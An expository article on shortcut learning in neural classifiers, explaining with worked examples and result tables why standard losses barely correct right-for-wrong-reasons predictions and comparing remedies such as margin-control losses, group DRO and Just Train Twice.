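# Right answers for wrong reasons: why training on a loss or a reward leaves them uncorrected

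## Shortcuts, losses and why a correct answer is barely corrected

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts from a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but does not reliably do so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field. One kind of image classifier recognised cows well on grass but failed on cows in other places, because it had learned to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Another model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

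Both models gave mostly right answers on data like their training data, which makes the fault hard to remove. The usual training methods change a model roughly in proportion to how wrong it is, so a confident, correct answer causes almost no change, however the model reached it. (Wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts are a different problem.) A similar worry applies to language models that learn from an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The mechanism is easiest to see in a much simpler system, a classifier that sorts pictures of birds.

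### The Waterbirds task

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the shortcut. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water or forest. The model has to label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against forest, and the rest appear against the opposite background.

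That gives four groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports their sizes. The last column shows how well an ordinary classifier does on new images from each group, and comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues' slides for a talk on the same work.

| Group | Does the background match the bird? | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | Yes | 3,498 | 99.3% |
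| Landbirds on water | No | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | No | 56 | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | Yes | 1,057 | 96.3% |

The bird is the *core feature*, the feature that determines the correct label wherever the model is used. The background is the *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. In the terms used by *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), the core feature has the same distribution given the label in the training and test data, while the shortcut's distribution given the label changes. The shortcut gives the correct label on the 4,555 images with a matching background, called *shortcut-consistent examples*, and the wrong label on the other 240, called *shortcut-conflicting examples*. A model could therefore ignore the bird and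 still score 95% on data of this kind, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*.

Average accuracy hides this. The classifier in the table averages 97.3% when each group (a combination of label and shortcut) is weighted by its share of the training set. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 72.6% here. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier measured the same average but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%. Liu and colleagues' figure is probably higher because they chose their training settings by worst-group performance on a validation set.

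The classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained got every training image right, in all four groups, but failed on 40% of new images from its worst group. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would have seen no sign of this problem.

An ordinary test set can be just as uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve that task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. All three would also work on any test set with the same layout. The network had learned location, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

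### What a training step responds to

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model's output on an example fits the correct label. The *gradient* of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and how steep the rise is. *Standard training*, also known as empirical risk minimisation, reduces the average loss over the training set by gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Each step is based on the average of the examples' gradients, so the size of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example influences the model.

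Suppose that the classifier outputs a single score, positive for "waterbird" and negative for "landbird". The *margin*, m, is the model's score for the correct label: the score itself if the bird is a waterbird, and the score with its sign flipped if it is a landbird. The margin is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. The standard loss for this setting, the logistic loss, depends on the margin alone:

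loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The chain rule then splits the gradient into two factors:

gradient of the loss = −1/(1 + e^m) × gradient of the margin

The second factor shows which changes to the parameters would raise the margin on this example. The first sets how much the example counts. Apart from its minus sign, this weight equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same factor for classifiers with any number of classes.

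The weight falls quickly as the margin m grows. It is 0.5 at m = 0, where the model is undecided, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, so an example with a margin of 5 has about 1/75 the weight of an undecided one. The weight is close to 1 for a confident mistake.

This weight depends only on the margin, which measures how right the answer is but not why it is right. If two classifiers both label a picture of a gull on the sea with a margin of 5, one from the shape of the bird and the other from the water, the picture gets a weight of 0.007 in both cases. The picture still contains something the second classifier needs, because following the gradient of the margin can make it rely more on the bird as well as on the water. But that part of the gradient is also multiplied by 0.007.

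For many purposes, it is sensible to focus training on the examples a model gets wrong. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, wrote that training spends most of its computation on examples that the network already handles properly and "could be ignored", and they proposed sampling the informative ones more often. Zhao and colleagues disagree, arguing that neglecting well-classified examples worsens the model's internal representations. The case for neglecting them assumes that a model has little left to learn from an example it gets right, which is false when the model is right because of a shortcut.

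### Ninety-five cases and five

For example, suppose a model assigns one of two labels to each of 100 cases using two features, a core feature and a shortcut. Each feature has the value +1 or −1, which indicates one of the labels. The core feature indicates the correct label in all 100 cases, and the shortcut does so in 95. The model's score is a weighted sum of the two features. If training has so far picked up only the shortcut, the core feature has a weight of zero and the shortcut has some weight w. The margin is then w in the 95 cases where the features agree and −w in the 5 cases where they conflict.

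The best value of w is the one at which the two sets of cases pull equally hard in opposite directions:

95 × 1/(1 + e^w) = 5 × 1/(1 + e^(−w))

The solution is e^w = 19, so w = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. This is the logarithm of the odds that the shortcut is right, 95 to 5. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves more generally that in a logistic model with several independent features, a shortcut that is right with probability ρ contributes ln(ρ/(1−ρ)) to the score.

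At this point each of the 95 consistent cases pulls with a weight of 0.05 and each of the 5 conflicting cases with a weight of 0.95, so both sets total 4.75. The two totals cancel along the shortcut, so the model's reliance on it doesn't change. They add up to 9.5 along the core feature, because it is right in every case. The conflicting cases are 5% of the data but supply half the pull towards the core feature, and each one pulls as hard as 19 consistent ones.

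If training continues on all 100 cases, the weight on the core feature grows without limit and the weight on the shortcut settles at about half its earlier value. The small model eventually classifies every case correctly, including new ones where the features disagree.

Removing the 5 examples immediately cuts the pull towards the core feature from 9.5 to 4.75 and leaves nothing opposing the shortcut. As the model grows more confident on the remaining 95, their total pull falls to about 0.64 at a margin of 5 and about 0.004 at a margin of 10. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that whenever a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes all the margins grow without limit while the gradient shrinks to zero.

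The core feature also gains some weight during training. But the two features have the same value in each of the 95 remaining cases, so training on those cases changes both weights equally, and the shortcut's weight stays 2.94 higher however long training runs. On a case where the features disagree, the finished model puts 95% probability on the wrong label.

Even one conflicting example can change the classifier that training converges to. Alavi considers noiseless data in which an automatic editing step has spoiled one image, so that its core feature contradicts its label while the shortcut still fits. That image can make the classifier ignore the core feature completely. One genuine example whose shortcut contradicts its label is enough to give the core feature positive weight again.

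### Larger models

The good result with all 100 cases depends on the model having only two features. A large network can also get the conflicting examples right by memorising them.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, stress that the failure on Waterbirds is odd, because the bird fully determines the label and a model could bring its loss to zero from the bird alone. They reproduced the failure with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. The core feature always matched the label. The shortcut matched it about 90% of the time but had ten times the scale, and the other 298 inputs were noise. The trained model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for the training examples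 where the shortcut was right and had fitted the rest through their noise, which doesn't help on new examples.

The weight formula implies another drawback of memorising. Once the model has fitted a conflicting example through its noise, that example also has a large margin, so its influence on training shrinks like that of all the others.

Giving the conflicting examples more weight does not necessarily prevent this. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. They gave each group, meaning each combination of hair color and gender, the same total weight in the loss. The smallest network, which could not fit all of its training data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new images.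 The error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the data.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network for which the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input serves as a simpler shortcut. It proves that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The large margins on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label then slow all further learning, and the core feature stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on these examples and to zero on those where the shortcut conflicts with the label. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) had earlier analysed this kind of suppression, under a name that Combes and colleagues coined in 2018.

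That proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut. So the weight formula by itself shows that the examples a model already gets right will do little to teach it what it has neglected, but not that the model will never learn it.

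If the training set has no conflicting examples, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background fit the labels equally well. More training on those labels can't show which rule will hold up on other data, so a corrective signal has to come from another source.

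## The view that the loss function is at fault

Many training sets, including Waterbirds, contain examples that conflict with the shortcut, yet models trained on them still rely on it. Some researchers therefore think the problem lies in the loss. The logistic loss and its multiclass version, *cross-entropy*, keep falling as the margin grows, so a model can always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident about examples it already gets right. On this view, a loss that stopped falling at some point would make better use of the same data.

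### A precursor in animal learning

Psychologists knew of a similar effect by the late 1960s, when Leon Kamin showed that an animal can fail to learn about a perfectly reliable signal if it already has another one. In a typical experiment, the animal first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, again followed by food. When the tone later comes on by itself, the animal hardly responds to it, because the light has *blocked* learning about the tone.

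Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an explanation in 1972. In their model each cue has an associative strength, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes by the same rule:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

Suppose that food counts as 1 and the light has already reached a strength of 1. When the tone is added to the light, the difference between the food's value and the cues' total strength is zero, so the tone's strength stays at 0. If the animal had met both cues together from the start, and they were equally noticeable, each would have reached 0.5.

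In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, as in the gradient of the logistic loss, the remaining error scales everything the learner can learn from a trial, including about the second cue. But the rule is gradient descent on the *squared* error of a linear model, so blocking can occur without cross-entropy, at least when the first cue is never wrong.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues argue that cross-entropy causes something similar in neural networks, which they call gradient starvation. In their example, a network with 500 hidden units has to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points on a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. They then shift the points slightly so that a straight line fits between the classes with a gap of 0.1.

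After this small change, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary runs very close to the points, even though a curved one would leave much more room. The researchers tried training for longer, several standard ways to prevent overfitting, another optimiser and other architectures, but none of these restored the curved boundary. Their explanation is that the network learns the horizontal coordinate faster. Once that coordinate gives the right answers, the examples lose most of their weight in the gradient, leaving too little for the network to learn the vertical coordinate.

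To define the effect precisely, Pezeshki and colleagues treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. They then use a standard matrix decomposition to split what the network can learn from the training set into separate features. Each feature i has a strength s_i. The trained network has a response z_i* to it, which measures how far the network's outputs follow that feature across the training examples. Feature i starves feature j if

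dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

In words, making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j, although feature j itself has not changed.

The researchers prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a simplified setting with only two classes and two interacting features. They assume the network is so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its parameters throughout training (the *neural tangent kernel* regime). They also assume the features overlap only slightly, so that each belongs mainly to its own examples.

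### Penalising large outputs

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. With two classes the square of the output equals the square of the margin, so the loss on one example becomes

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.63 and rises again beyond it. An example with a larger margin now pulls the margin back down.

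In Pezeshki and colleagues' equations, the penalty makes each example's weight in the gradient evolve independently of the others. These weights all follow the same equation, so every example ends up with the same weight and therefore the same margin.

In the earlier example with 95 consistent cases and 5 conflicting ones, standard training on all 100 cases leaves the shortcut with about half the weight it had when it was the only feature the model used. With the penalty, the best solution gives the core feature a weight of 1.63 and the shortcut a weight of exactly zero, because any reliance on the shortcut would make the margins unequal.

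Without the 5 conflicting cases, the penalty no longer helps. If the model starts with a weight of 2.94 on the shortcut and none on the core feature, its margin of 2.94 is too large, and training lowers both weights equally until they add up to 1.63. This leaves the shortcut at about 2.29 and the core feature at −0.65. The model still gets every conflicting case wrong, by the same margin as before.

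Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75% on average.

Standard training scored 23.7% on the test images and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A model trained on grey images, with no colour to learn, scored 73.0%. Two rival methods, invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, scored 67.1% and 68.7%, but both require knowing which subset each training image comes from. However, the researchers chose every method's settings using the test distribution, which is not available in practice. They describe the result only as a sign that the penalty can control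 which features a network learns.

The network trained with the penalty still used colour. On images with a colour but no digit, both it and the standard network scored 9.4%, because both followed the colour. But the penalised network was less confident about the colour and had also learned the shapes, which usually determined its answer when an image had both.

Colored MNIST also differs from Waterbirds in that a digit's colour predicts its training label better than its shape does. Even an ideal classifier for the training data would therefore use colour, so the failure is not simply the result of a poor loss.

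The hair-colour task from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is a better test in this respect. Only 1,387 of its 162,000 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men. Standard training had an average accuracy of 94.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 40.4%. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy by three points. For this task, Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant that penalises the output's distance from a target, with a separate target and penalty for each class. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which uses a group label for every training image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%.

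### Why the largest margin can favour the shortcut

Puli and colleagues recommend the same penalty but explain the failure differently. They start from their linear model, which fitted all its training examples but did worse than guessing when the shortcut reversed. The model had only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, about 100 of which conflicted with the shortcut, so its size does not obviously explain the failure.

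They point instead to the solution gradient descent approaches. When a linear classifier can fit every example, many sets of weights fit them all. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves toward the *max-margin* classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose there is only one conflicting example. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on that feature, so its sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut has ten times the scale, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives every consistent example a margin of 1. The sum of squares is then only 0.01, but the conflicting example has a margin of −1.

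The model can make up the missing 2 from the noise. Each example has 298 noise inputs, and their values together identify it. Small weights spread over all of them can add 2 to that example's margin while adding only about 2²/298, or 0.013, to the squared norm of the weights. They typically change the other examples' margins by only about 0.12, which a slightly larger weight on the shortcut offsets. Using the shortcut and memorising the noise takes a total squared norm of less than 0.05, compared with 1 for using the core feature. The max-margin classifier therefore relies mainly on the shortcut.

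Adding more noise inputs makes memorising even easier, because the benefit to the memorised example grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the side effects grow only with its square root. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is strong enough and few enough examples conflict with it. This can happen even when there are fewer inputs than training examples.

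The theorem does not quite cover the experiment that motivated it. The proof requires more than 80 inputs for each conflicting example, while the experiment had about three. The rough calculation above gives about 1.3 for memorising 100 conflicting examples, which is more than for using the core feature. In another run with 200 inputs, the linear model still gave the shortcut some weight but scored 100% on the test data. The failure evidently depends on how much noise there is to memorise, and the theorem only partly explains it.

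An ordinary penalty on large weights is not a good remedy. In a similar experiment it raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger penalties made the results worse. Puli and colleagues suggest this happens because the shortcut achieves the same margin with smaller weights.

If the margins must instead be *equal*, the core feature is enough, because it is always right and can give every example the same margin. The shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, so a model that used it would have to cancel the difference exactly in all 1,000 examples, which is practically impossible with only 298 noise weights. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are fewer inputs than examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on this data uses only the core feature.

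### Margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues propose four losses that favour equal margins. Each falls until the margin reaches a certain value and rises beyond it:

- The damped loss (σ-damp) multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and then applies the logistic loss. It is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T, where T is a setting that the researcher chooses.
- The stitched loss (σ-stitch) is the logistic loss up to a threshold u. Above that it treats a margin of m as if it were 2u − m.
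- The log penalty (marg-log) adds λ log(1 + m²) to the logistic loss.
- The fourth is spectral decoupling, which adds a multiple of m².

All four reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy on the linear task. Puli and colleagues then compared them on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model has to label online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is mentions of particular demographic groups. The comparison includes Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which both train a first model to find the examples that need special treatment.

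The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The researchers chose the settings for the first figure in each cell using a validation set with group labels. They chose the settings for the second using only the ordinary labels, based on average accuracy with each class weighted equally.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
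| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beats standard training in every column, and without group labels they also beat both two-stage methods. They also train faster, taking about a minute per epoch (one pass through the training data) on Waterbirds, compared with six minutes for Just Train Twice.

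The gains are real but smaller than earlier results suggested. On CelebA, spectral decoupling improved on standard training by 43 points in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment but by only 9 in Puli and colleagues'. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which was 40.4% in the first experiment and 72.8% in the second. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two runs of standard training on CelebA differed widely. The comparison with Correct-n-Contrast on Waterbirds is debatable, since the method's inventors reported a better result for it. Puli and colleagues say this result depended on unusual settings for the first model, taken from earlier work on the same dataset.

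The second figures show how much the results depend on group labels. Without the labels, spectral decoupling loses 11 points on CelebA, even with the same loss function. Part of the correction comes from someone who already knows the shortcut and can measure its effect on a validation set.

The theorems of Puli and colleagues assume a core feature that always determines the label, but the losses also helped on CelebA, where it does not. When they trained a model on equal numbers of images from each group, many of the images it still got wrong had incorrect labels, such as blond people labelled as not blond.

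### Where the two explanations differ

Gradient starvation mainly describes the course of training, in which the network learns one feature first and this leaves too little gradient for the others. According to the max-margin explanation, the classifier that gradient descent approaches may itself rely more on the shortcut than on other features, so even unlimited training may not correct the problem.

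Puli and colleagues argue that starvation theory cannot account for their linear example. Pezeshki and colleagues' proof requires the inner product of any two training examples to be close to zero. In the linear example, two cases with the same label and the same shortcut have an inner product of 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101, plus or minus some noise. The theory doesn't apply there, yet spectral decoupling still achieves 100% test accuracy. Equal margins explain its success in both settings, since Pezeshki and colleagues' own equations also lead to equal margins.

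The max-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set but not on how heavily each is weighted. If the problem is where training converges, giving the conflicting examples more weight will not change a linear model's final classifier. Discarding some of the consistent examples can change it, although this also makes overfitting more likely. The max-margin explanation fits the failure of reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues saw in their larger networks.

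Puli and colleagues' theorem applies to cross-entropy and any other loss whose tail falls off exponentially, and they leave open what happens with slower-falling tails. Squared error, by contrast, is itself a kind of margin control. For labels of +1 and −1, the squared error on an example with margin m is (1 − m)², which is lowest when m is exactly 1 and penalises any larger margin.

In the example with 95 consistent and 5 conflicting cases, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. Gradient descent quickly gets the sum of the two weights right, but it takes 19 times as long to separate them because only the 5 conflicting cases distinguish the features. If training stops early, the model still relies on the shortcut.

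Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this kind of delay. They prove for linear regression with squared error that when the minority is small and varies little, both the final model and the path towards it stay close to those of a model trained only on the majority. They also trained an image network on the majority alone and then on all the data, of which the minority made up about 3%. The second stage took an average of 469 epochs, compared with the 200 to 300 typical of a whole training run, and the parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall size.

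The minority in that work can be any small group, whether or not its examples conflict with a shortcut. Still, these results count against the strongest version of the view, that cross-entropy is the sole cause, because a model can also neglect a useful feature for a long time under squared error. They do not refute the narrower claim that cross-entropy can favour the shortcut even at the end of training.

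### Predictive features and available ones

Both explanations assume that the shortcut has some advantage besides predicting the label. In Pezeshki and colleagues' theory it is stronger, and in Puli and colleagues' example it has a larger scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that "strength" combines. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input.

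They generated data in which they could vary a feature's predictiveness and availability independently. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. They made the shortcut no more predictive than that and increased its availability by scaling it up. They then measured how much more each model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. This comparison matters because a shortcut that carries information about the label deserves some weight.

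When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues found the same tendency in ResNet-18, a standard image network, when it classified pictures containing a circle and a square. The colour of the square was the core feature and the colour of the circle was the shortcut. Enlarging the circle made the network rely too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a picture, are common shortcuts.

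Linear models, by contrast, showed little bias. Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a network with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type will favour available features, while a linear network will not. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' linear example, where a larger scale was enough to make the model rely on the shortcut. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues' core feature is wrong 10% of the time and their inputs contain no separate noise to memorise, so a linear model cannot fit every example. It then has a single best solution, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight. Scale becomes decisive when many solutions fit the data perfectly and the size of the weights determines which one the model learns.

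If the architecture also makes some features easier to learn, changing the loss addresses only part of the problem. In practice, a shortcut's availability also can't be fully separated from how often it agrees with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in trained networks and finds that it rises as the shortcut agrees with the label more often. The measure can miss a shortcut when there are several. On Waterbirds, where most birds are landbirds and this imbalance itself acts as a shortcut, the measure failed to detect another shortcut that the network learned later.

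### Larger steps instead of a new loss

Raising the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, can provide some of the benefit of margin control without changing the loss. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that standard training with a learning rate of 0.0001 beat a run with one tenth of that rate by about 20 points of worst-group accuracy. At its best, the run with the larger rate had a loss of about 0.4 on both consistent and conflicting examples, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.7. The researchers think large steps make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing far apart.

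Barsbey and colleagues studied learning rates more systematically in 2025, with a range of datasets, models and optimisers. They found that high rates make networks more robust to shortcuts, and compare well with other settings and other ways of restraining a network. They explain the effect differently, arguing that large steps lead a network to make confident mistakes on examples that conflict with the shortcut, which gives those examples a strong influence on what the network learns next.

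Puli and colleagues observed small, even margins late in training, while Barsbey and colleagues emphasise large errors. Both could be true at different stages of training, and in either case the conflicting examples keep their influence for longer. The results weaken the argument for replacing cross-entropy, since a good learning rate restores much of the lost worst-group accuracy, but finding that rate is harder. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight penalty on CelebA. Only two brought standard training above 60% worst-group accuracy, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight.

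### When neglect is useful

Ignoring extra features can be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues themselves point out that gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting. If the strongest feature in the training data works equally well on new data, a network that learns only that feature avoids learning many weak, accidental patterns. They conjecture that this may be part of the reason very large networks generalise as well as they do.

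So no loss is best for every purpose. A loss that spreads a model's reliance over more features helps if the neglected features are sound and may do harm if they are noise, and the examples' labels don't show which they are. On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues accepted a three-point drop in average accuracy for a large improvement on blond men. Someone who expected new photographs to resemble the old ones, and cared only about the average, would have had no reason to accept that drop.

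Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment from Parascandolo and colleagues, in which a network learns from a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in each position. The network can fit the book perfectly by learning to play chess or by just following the arrows. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the book contains everything needed to learn chess, and that the fault is that learning stops once the network can read the arrows. Margin control can help if some arrows are wrong or harder to read than others, because the margins are then uneven. If every arrow is correct and equally clear, a network that only reads arrows can already have the same margin on every position, so margin-control losses will not push it to learn chess.

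## The view that training errors hold the missing signal

If a few arrows in the chess book point to the wrong move, a network that only follows arrows will get exactly those positions wrong. Many researchers have built methods on this idea. A model that relies on a shortcut misclassifies the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so its mistakes show which examples need more weight. On this view, the standard loss is good enough if training concentrates on the right examples.

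### What group labels make possible

The benchmark for these methods is what researchers can achieve when someone has already labelled every training example with its group. For that case Sagawa and colleagues developed *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. It replaces the average loss over the whole training set with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

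In the earlier example, the 95 consistent cases form one group and the 5 conflicting cases form another. Relying on the shortcut lowers the loss on the 95 but raises it on the 5. Only the group with the higher loss now counts, so the best weight for the shortcut is zero. The core feature lowers the loss in both groups, so training still gives it weight.

Group DRO stops working once a large network has memorised the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an unusually strong penalty on large weights, or stopped training early. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

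Group labels are expensive, and assigning them requires knowing what the shortcut is. The methods below are meant to recover the same information from a model's errors.

### A deliberately biased model

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first asked when a misleading correlation does harm. They trained a model to name the digits in a version of Colored MNIST where the colour predicted the digit in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the model scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a model that had trained on such images. When they reversed the task, so that the model had to name the colour and the digit was the misleading clue, the model scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it did harm only when the misleading feature was easier to learn than the correct one.

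The harmful case was also visible in the training curves. The loss on shortcut-consistent images fell quickly to almost zero. The loss on shortcut-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the first loss was almost zero.

Learning from Failure exploits this gap by training two networks side by side. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. Its loss, the *generalised cross-entropy*, is

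loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which is small when the network is confidently wrong. With two classes and q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.05 has its weight cut from 0.95 to 0.21, while the weight of an example with p = 0.95 stays at about 0.05. The network largely gives up on the examples that contradict what it learned first. In the example with 95 and 5 cases, a model that uses only the shortcut settles at a shortcut weight of 5.89 under this loss, twice the 2.94 it reaches under the logistic loss.

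The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

W = (loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

Suppose the biased network has reached that weight of 5.89 and the second network still gives every label equal probability in every case. A conflicting case then has a weight of 0.89 and a consistent one a weight of 0.004. In total, the 5 conflicting cases outweigh the 95 consistent ones by about twelve to one.

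Nam and colleagues tested the method with as few as 0.5% of the training images conflicting with the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image distortion such as blur or noise, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 31.7%. Both results were better than the 59.7% and 29.3% reached by group DRO, which had the group labels.

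### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, is simpler. It uses an ordinary model as the biased one and stops its training early, before it has memorised the conflicting examples. There are three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These are the *error set*.
3. Train a second network on the whole training set, with each member of the error set repeated λ times.

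On Waterbirds the best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100, and on CelebA they were T = 1 and λ = 50. If T is too large, the first network fits all the training data and the error set is empty. If T is too small, the network has learned almost nothing and its errors are uninformative.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with several others on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. The comparison includes *CVaR DRO*, which at every step minimises the average loss on the fixed share of examples whose loss is currently highest. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

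| Method | Group labels for training data? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

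Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The average is 75%, as in the preprint, but Liu and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well as group DRO there. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 7.6 points on CelebA and by 1.5 to 4 points on the others.

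### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels, which the method itself had not used in training, to see which images the first network had misclassified. On Waterbirds the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where standard training does worst. But these made up only 19.1% of the error set. The group sizes and the rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that it held roughly 260 images, in these proportions:

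| Group | Does the background match the bird? | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | Yes | 73% | 1% |
| Landbirds on water | No | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | No | 1% | 19% |
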